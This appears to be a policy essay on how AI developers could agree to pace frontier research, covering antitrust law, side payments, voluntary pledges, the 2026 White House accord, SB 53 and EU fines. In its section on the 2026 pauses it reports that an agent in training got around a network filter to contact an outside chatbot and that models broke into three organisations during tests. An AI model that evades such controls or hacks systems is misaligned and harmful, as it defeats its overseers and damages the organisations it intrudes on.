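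In a business review letter, the Justice Department states whether it currently intends to challenge a plan that companies have described to it. The FTC offers similar advisory opinions. Such guidance suits a joint testing programme, and a judge may find it persuasive, but it doesn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs like those in Buist.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection to joint research and standard-setting. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying venture, and if the members have notified the government, a successful plaintiff gets only actual damages instead of triple damages. L and S could use the Act for a joint safety laboratory and split the cost equally, by revenue, or by fleet size. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, except to protect the venture's confidential information,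 and a pacing agreement would impose almost exactly that kind of restriction.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a law for mobilising industry for national defence, offers the strongest antitrust protection now available. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* describes how it works. The President authorises a voluntary agreement. After consulting the FTC chairman, the Attorney General must find that the agreement is necessary for a national-defence objective and that no less restrictive alternative would reasonably achieve that objective. The government normally publishes the agreement and holds the meetings in public. Companies that follow the terms have a defence against antitrust claims, unless they set out to break the law.

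Trump has used section 708 twice in his second term, for munitions and for nuclear fuel. Both uses aimed to expand production, whereas a pacing agreement would restrict it. Developers could argue that preventing AI-driven cyberattacks is a defence objective, but no published court decision defines the section's scope. The political obstacle is larger, because Trump, who calls fear of AI a hoax, would have to start the process, and Ferguson would be consulted.

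Congress could instead write an exemption for pacing. It would have to decide who may join, how newcomers get a share and who supervises the division, or the exemption could become the protected club that Ferguson fears. Congress would also have to override state antitrust laws, since subscribers could otherwise bring a similar case under California's. An exemption would permit developers to agree but wouldn't make an unwilling developer join.

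A government limit binds unwilling companies too, and it avoids the main problem because companies that obey a law aren't agreeing with each other. They may lobby for the limit together, and even propose how to divide it, but carrying out that division before the government adopts it would be a private agreement. A state could also impose a limit. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court allowed a California programme that held back part of the raisin crop to support prices, because the restriction came from the state. Later cases require a clear state policy and active supervision by officials.

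The White House accord of September 2026 meets neither condition for a research cap, even at the federal level. Its signatories promised audits, safety standards and regular meetings, but Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. If the companies used one of those meetings to discuss training schedules, the President's signature on the accord wouldn't protect them from antitrust liability.

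Courts might also impose a limit. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* describes a suit that four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, filed on 12 November under California's unfair competition law. They want a judge to bar OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models. If the nonprofits won, every defendant's allowance would be zero and developers outside the case would gain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are also defending a separate suit that accuses them of agreeing to slow down.

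### Paying a rival to shrink

In the race models, a leader could sometimes keep a laggard in an agreement by paying it. The closest legal precedent for such a payment is *Competition Authority v. Beef Industry Development Society* (case C-209/07), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2008. European competition law can apply to American developers because they sell their services in Europe, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

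Ireland had far more beef-processing capacity than it needed. In 2002, its ten main processors formed a society that planned to remove about a quarter of that capacity. Companies that stayed in the industry would compensate those that left. The departing companies would close their plants, stay out of Irish beef processing for two years and not let their land be used for it for five. They also couldn't sell their equipment to new Irish competitors.

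The money would come from a levy on the companies that stayed. Each would pay €2 per animal up to its usual volume *t*, and €11 per animal beyond that. A processor that handled a larger number *q* would therefore owe

2*t* + 11(*q* − *t*) euros.

With a usual volume of 100,000 animals, it would pay €200,000. If it grew to 120,000, it would pay €420,000, so the last 20,000 animals would cost it more than the first 100,000.

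The Irish Competition Authority went to court to stop the plan. The High Court sided with the processors, and on appeal Ireland's Supreme Court referred the question to the European court. The European judges held that the plan's object was to restrict competition, so the authority didn't have to prove any effect on prices. Each company has to decide its own policy independently, and the processors had replaced those decisions with a common plan. Without it, the judges observed, the processors could have improved their profits only by competing harder or merging. The judges objected that the €11 rate discouraged the remaining companies from growing, and that the limits on land and equipment kept newcomers out. The processors' wish to solve a crisis in their industry made no difference at this stage.

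Under European law, unlike the American per se rule, companies can still justify an agreement that restricts competition by showing that it brings real benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. The case went back to Ireland on this point, but the processors withdrew in 2011 before the courts settled it.

Developers would have a better argument than the processors did. They could point to an avoided catastrophe instead of higher profits, and Gan's finding that one developer slowing alone achieves little would help them show that a joint cut is necessary. The European Commission also set a more encouraging precedent in 1999, when it approved an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models, because this would save buyers money and benefit the environment. But those makers hadn't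 agreed on how many machines each would sell, so their deal is more like a capability checkpoint than a division of 180 units.

A side payment would make the developers' agreement harder to defend. Suppose L and S cap their research at 144 and 36 units, and L pays S each quarter after an auditor confirms that S has complied. Making the payment conditional keeps S in compliance in the repeated-agreement model, but in court it would be clear evidence that L was paying a competitor to hold back. A fixed sum would avoid the beef levy's penalty on growth, though L would still be paying S to limit its research.

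American law is at least as strict. In *Palmer v. BRG of Georgia* (1990), a company that taught bar exam courses left the Georgia market, and its remaining rival paid it a fee for every student. The price of the course rose from $150 to more than $400. The Supreme Court held the deal illegal per se.

L can still pay S for something other than restraint. It could rent S's idle chips at the market price or license S's safety tools, as long as neither contract limits S's research. A government could also charge L a levy and pay S a grant for cutting back, or issue permits that L buys from S. S could then sue if it wasn't paid, which would be very difficult if its only claim rested on an illegal contract with L.

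## Voluntary commitments and legal entitlements compared

The form of a promise determines whether S can sue over a missed payment. Suppose L and S have agreed to limits of 144 and 36 units of capability research, respectively. L could announce its limit in an interview, put it in a company policy, sign a commitment to it at the White House, agree to it in a contract, or receive it as a permit. The form also determines what S can do if L uses 200 units, and what L can do if someone later cuts its limit to 100.

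| Form | Who can enforce it | Remedy | How a developer gets out | Compensation for a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody directly | Bad publicity | Says something else | None |
| Company policy | Nobody, unless a law adopts it | Bad publicity, or a fine under that law | Publishes a new version | None |
| Signed accord | Other signatories, informally | Pressure, or their own withdrawal | Stops complying | None |
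| Contract | The other party | Damages, sometimes a court order | Renegotiates, pays, or waits for it to expire | Whatever the contract provides |
| Statutory duty or permit | A regulator; holders can challenge an unlawful cut | Fines, orders, lost permits | Gives up the regulated activity | Usually none |
| Property or priority right | The holder, even against the government | Court order or payment | Sells or abandons it | Usually, if the government takes it |

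Statements, policies and accords are voluntary commitments. Contracts, permits and property rights can give their holders a legal entitlement.

### From an announcement to a contract

A voluntary pledge can name a specific amount and still be unenforceable and easy to meet. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" over four years to research on controlling AI far more capable than people. In May 2024, just after the company disbanded the team responsible, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything near that amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The researchers had no claim they could take to court. The pledge would also have become easier to meet as OpenAI grew, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. If a company's compute doubles every six months, 20% of what it had in July 2023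 is 1.25% of what it has two years later.

A written policy gives outsiders a text to compare with the company's conduct. But the company interprets the text, judges its own compliance and decides when to rewrite it. An accord adds other signatories, who can respond to a breach by abandoning their own promises. In the repeated-agreement model, that threat can be enough to make every signatory comply. If the threat fails, S can punish L only by racing too, which makes the original danger worse.

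At least one contract has already limited a developer's compute. Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI used to restrict the size of the models Microsoft could train on its own. In October 2025 the companies announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence independently but kept compute thresholds on models it builds toward that goal with OpenAI's technology. These limits were part of a commercial bargain and had nothing to do with safety.

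Because of the antitrust risk, L would do better to make such a promise to a government customer, an investor or an insurer than to S. Even then, the promise would be hard to enforce. Courts normally compensate the other party for its loss, and a government could hardly prove what it lost when L ran an extra experiment. The parties could agree on damages in advance, which American courts will enforce if the sum is a reasonable estimate of the harm but not if it is a penalty. But L might still profit from breaking the promise and paying the damages. If the agreed sum is $150 million and the extra research is worth $200 million to L, L gains $50 million.

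### Permits and property

A permit is much harder for its holder to rewrite than a voluntary commitment, since only a regulator or legislature can change its terms. But it doesn't guarantee that the holder will keep its share. Under the US Clean Air Act, which set up a market in sulphur dioxide allowances in 1990, each allowance is a limited authorisation to emit that "does not constitute a property right", and the government keeps the power to end or limit it.

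In late 2005, power companies were trading allowances to emit one ton for around $1,600 each. The Environmental Protection Agency had just adopted a stricter programme that would require many plants to hand in two or more allowances per ton. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had no authority to devalue the allowances that way. The agency then created a separate programme in which companies could use only new allowances. At the 2012 auction, an old allowance sold for less than a dollar. The holders had a legal share throughout, and one of them won in court against the agency, but nobody compensated them for the fall in value.

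Fishing permits work similarly. In 1997 Congress cancelled the permits of a company that had spent tens of millions of dollars converting a trawler to catch mackerel and herring in the Atlantic. A trial court awarded the company about $37 million, but an appeals court reversed the award in 2004 because the company had never owned a right to fish those waters.

This weakness is useful to a regulator. If algorithms improve as quickly as assumed earlier, a cap of 180 units has to fall to 90 after a year. At $10 million a permit, buying back 90 permits would cost the government $900 million in the first year. The government could cancel them without paying if the law had a clause like the one in the Clean Air Act. But L and S would be reluctant to pay much for permits, or to save them for later years, if the regulator could cancel them so easily.

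A property right is stronger because the US Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a federal programme that required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop to support prices. The Court acknowledged that a limit on production might hurt growers just as much, but said the means matter under the Constitution as well as the effect.

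Developers already have this kind of property in their chips. The government would have to pay L if it seized 490 units of L's compute. But if it only barred L from using them for capability research, L could still sell the computing power to customers, and a court would probably not require compensation. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), brewers argued that the state owed them compensation because its alcohol ban had left their buildings nearly worthless, and they lost.

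A priority right gives its holder a place in the queue, as senior water rights do on the Colorado River. When senior users take the available water in a dry year, junior users get no compensation, because they never had a claim to it. A developer with a junior compute right would likewise get no compensation when compute was short.

### The record of the 2023 and 2024 pledges

Fifteen American AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Apple joined in July 2024. The White House (2024) called the commitments "cornerstones of responsible AI innovation" and said that President Biden's executive order on AI had built on them. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

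In 2025, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and two colleagues scored all sixteen companies on how far their public conduct matched the eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed. A company may guard its weights well but say little about it, since a detailed description would help a thief. But a rival deciding whether to keep its own pledge has the same limited evidence as the researchers. If L can't tell whether S has kept a pledge, S's good behaviour gives L no extra reason to cooperate.

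At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries went further by promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Each also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit in February 2025. According to ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development*, the companies might have to scrap models that they couldn't build or deploy safely.

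Twelve companies eventually published frameworks. Researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded them on 65 criteria borrowed from risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The scores measure the quality of the documents against a demanding standard, so a low score doesn't mean that a company broke its promise. But a company could keep the Seoul promise on paper with a fairly weak framework.

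No signatory at either event promised to give up a particular amount of compute, revenue or time. The pledges are therefore better evidence of whether companies follow through on safety procedures than of whether they would accept such a cut. Companies would probably comply less with a cut, because they would lose more from it than from following procedures.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

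Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

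Anthropic's reasoning resembles Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which only a developer with a lead can slow down for safety without losing the race. Anthropic's policy in effect includes the same condition.

If every developer adopted the same condition, however, two that were level could both continue, each because of the other, and one that was behind would never have to pause. The condition also depends on the company's private estimate of its lead, so outsiders can't easily tell when it applies. OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar escape clause, which allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

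Nobody could stop Anthropic from changing the policy, because no rival, customer or regulator had a right to the old version. Developers that had counted on Anthropic to pause received nothing. But the change was also a poor guide to what the company would do. Within eight months, Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, even though no policy required it to.

### The pauses of 2026

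OpenAI held back the most. Holland & Knight report that after the Hugging Face breach, it paused some training, slowed development more broadly and stopped work on its Astra model. OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, describes two weeks without deployment-focused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The company also kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

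A second incident led to a broader halt. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer, after its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests. Meta delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. Zuckerberg mentioned the delay in September and suggested it showed that the industry didn't need a common slowdown because companies could decide for themselves.

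Each company's investors paid for staff and equipment during its delay, and its customers waited longer for new models. No rival compensated it or announced a delay of the same length in response. The summer pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic overlapped, but each followed the company's own security failures. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 on 12 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI's September incident, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, two days after the news about GPT-6.1.

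This record partly supports Zuckerberg, because companies did accept delays that no law required. But they mostly stopped after something had gone wrong, when continuing would have brought lawsuits and more bad press. OpenAI already faces a class action over the breach, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse OpenAI. A company that is willing to pause after its own accident may still refuse to cut back to prevent another company's.

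The same article cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before the breach and that executives had pressed for faster testing. If that is right, voluntary restraint failed when it would have required the least sacrifice.

### The White House accord

The developers' most prominent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed the one-page document with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump’s AI Accord*, in the National Law Review, describes the document's four layers.

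1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. The text mentions cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

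The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord contains no penalty, supervising agency or legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies do not have to publish the audits, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor or testing method. S could learn that L's auditor was satisfied without knowing whether that auditor had applied the same test as S's auditor.

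Trump soon gave the job of overseeing AI to a new task force. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC lead it. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

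On 3 December, the task force and the signatories set deadlines. CNA reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards and "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The companies therefore have to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that the participants haven't fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must cover.

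The dates make compliance with the accord easier to check. Anyone can ask on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. If Meta hasn't, the White House can complain, exclude it from meetings or ask Congress for a law, but can't fine it for breaking the accord.

The accord doesn't set a limit on compute, a rate of progress, a baseline or a rule for dividing a cut. Its only sentence bearing on costs is "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. In practice, each signatory will pay for its own team and auditor. This suits six very large companies but would be hardest on a newcomer that wanted to join.

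The omission probably made the accord possible. Six companies with different fleets, customers and views on pacing could agree on audits because audits don't transfer anything from one company to another. Nvidia, which sells chips to the others, also had little reason to sign a limit on compute. A research cap would have reopened the arguments about fleets and baselines and created an antitrust problem. The document does say that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

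### Deception and false advertising

Even without a new law, a company can get into legal trouble for lying about a voluntary promise. The FTC can act against claims that are likely to mislead consumers about something that matters to them. If L advertised that it had kept to 144 units of research when it had used 200, the FTC could seek an order against it.

A company's first FTC order usually costs it little, and the serious penalties come later if it violates that order. In 2011, Facebook settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises. It paid no fine but accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019, the FTC said Facebook had violated that order, and the company paid $5 billion.

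S could also sue L directly in some cases. The Lanham Act, a federal trademark law that covers false advertising, lets a company sue a competitor whose false claims cost it sales. S would have to show that customers chose L partly because of its claim about pacing. Investors can also sue if a company sells shares using a prospectus that contains an important falsehood, which matters for Anthropic now that it has described its safety plans in a prospectus.

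These routes all deal with false claims about the past or present, or promises that a company never meant to keep. They don't stop a company from openly changing its mind. When Anthropic published its new policy in February, it gave customers and investors accurate notice that the old promise no longer applied. A developer afraid of deception suits might also promise less, or replace "we will pause" with "we may consider pausing".

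### California makes companies follow their own policies

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer chooses most of the content, but must legally follow the framework once it has published it. The law also prohibits the developer from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except those made reasonably and in good faith.

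Suppose L's framework capped capability research at 15% to reduce risk. If L then used 20%, it would probably have broken the law. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it, so S could not bring its own case. S could also pursue more research itself without violating anything, because its revenue is just below the level at which a framework is required.

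L could also leave lawfully. The statute gives a developer 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification. L could raise its cap on 1 March, expand its research that day and not tell the public until 31 March. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a delay like this before rivals can see what a firm is doing makes cheating more attractive.

A company can avoid even that step by keeping its strictest promises out of the framework. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic has one document for California and another that it treats as real, which suggests that this has already happened. Heavier state penalties for breaking a framework give companies a stronger reason to promise less in it.

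*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the law also gives the state no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The Attorney General has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and suspicion. The maximum fine is also small. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was pending, according to a California Assembly analysis, and $1 million is about an hour's revenue for L.

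Illinois has adopted a stricter version of the idea. According to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, large developers there will need yearly independent audits from 2028, and fines can reach $3 million after the first violation. Auditors must be free of financial conflicts of interest, which the White House accord does not require.

### European duties and fines

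The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report major incidents and protect their systems, whether or not they have agreed to do so. They can show that they comply by following a code of practice that the European Commission approved in 2025, or in some other way. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still binds both companies.

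Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If L's and S's revenues were in euros, L could be fined up to €285 million and S up to €15 million. The Commission can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might cost the developer more than the fine.

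To end its duties under the Act, a developer would have to stop offering its models to customers in the EU; publishing a new policy wouldn't be enough. But the Act doesn't limit how much research a company may do. L could comply with every duty while using 640 units for capability research, so European law doesn't entitle L or S to a share of anything.

### Quick promises and slower laws

The best argument for voluntary terms is their speed. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in the same essay that proposed them, and the signatories of the White House accord went from a one-page text to a list of deadlines in just over two months. Illinois, by contrast, passed its law in 2026 but won't require audits until 2028, and the European Commission couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models until two years after the EU's Act came into force. A developer may finish a new model every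 90 days, or about eight during a two-year wait.

Voluntary terms are also easier to correct. A company that discovers its 15% cap is blocking useful safety research can change it quickly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the dilemma for governments, which may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early but leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 addresses this only in part. From 2027, a state agency must recommend updates to the law's definition of a frontier model every year, but the legislature still has to adopt them.

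A company can also promise more than a legislature would pass. Anthropic's draft federal law is much narrower than the company's own conduct. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model could soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The draft would apply to developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, so it would at least cover a rich laboratory with no products.

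But because voluntary commitments are easy to revise, developers can also relax them. A developer is most tempted to do so when its rivals are catching up, which is also when the others most need the commitment to hold. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) said the companies want government-backed rules because such rules could hold everyone to the same limit at the same time. Some senators have considered giving the commerce secretary power to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would bind unwilling companies too, although it wouldn't divide a cut among them.

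The repeated-agreement model shows how much a binding rule could add. In the earlier example, the laggard earned 4 per period by complying, 10 in a period when it cheated and 3 in the race that followed. With a weight of 0.75 on the next period, it cheated. An expected fine *F* for cheating changes the condition to

*c* ≥ (1 − *w*)(*d* − *F*) + *wp*.

With those numbers, the laggard complies once *F* is at least 3, without any payment from the leader. At a weight of 0.70, no side payment could keep both developers in the agreement, but a fine of about 3.7 would, because it reduces the gain from cheating.

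*F* is the expected fine, so if a regulator catches only half of all violations, the actual fine has to be 6 instead of 3. If one unit in the model is worth $10 million, the laggard's fine would have to be $60 million. The EU's maximum for a company with S's revenue is about a quarter of that, and California would have to prove sixty separate violations to reach $60 million.
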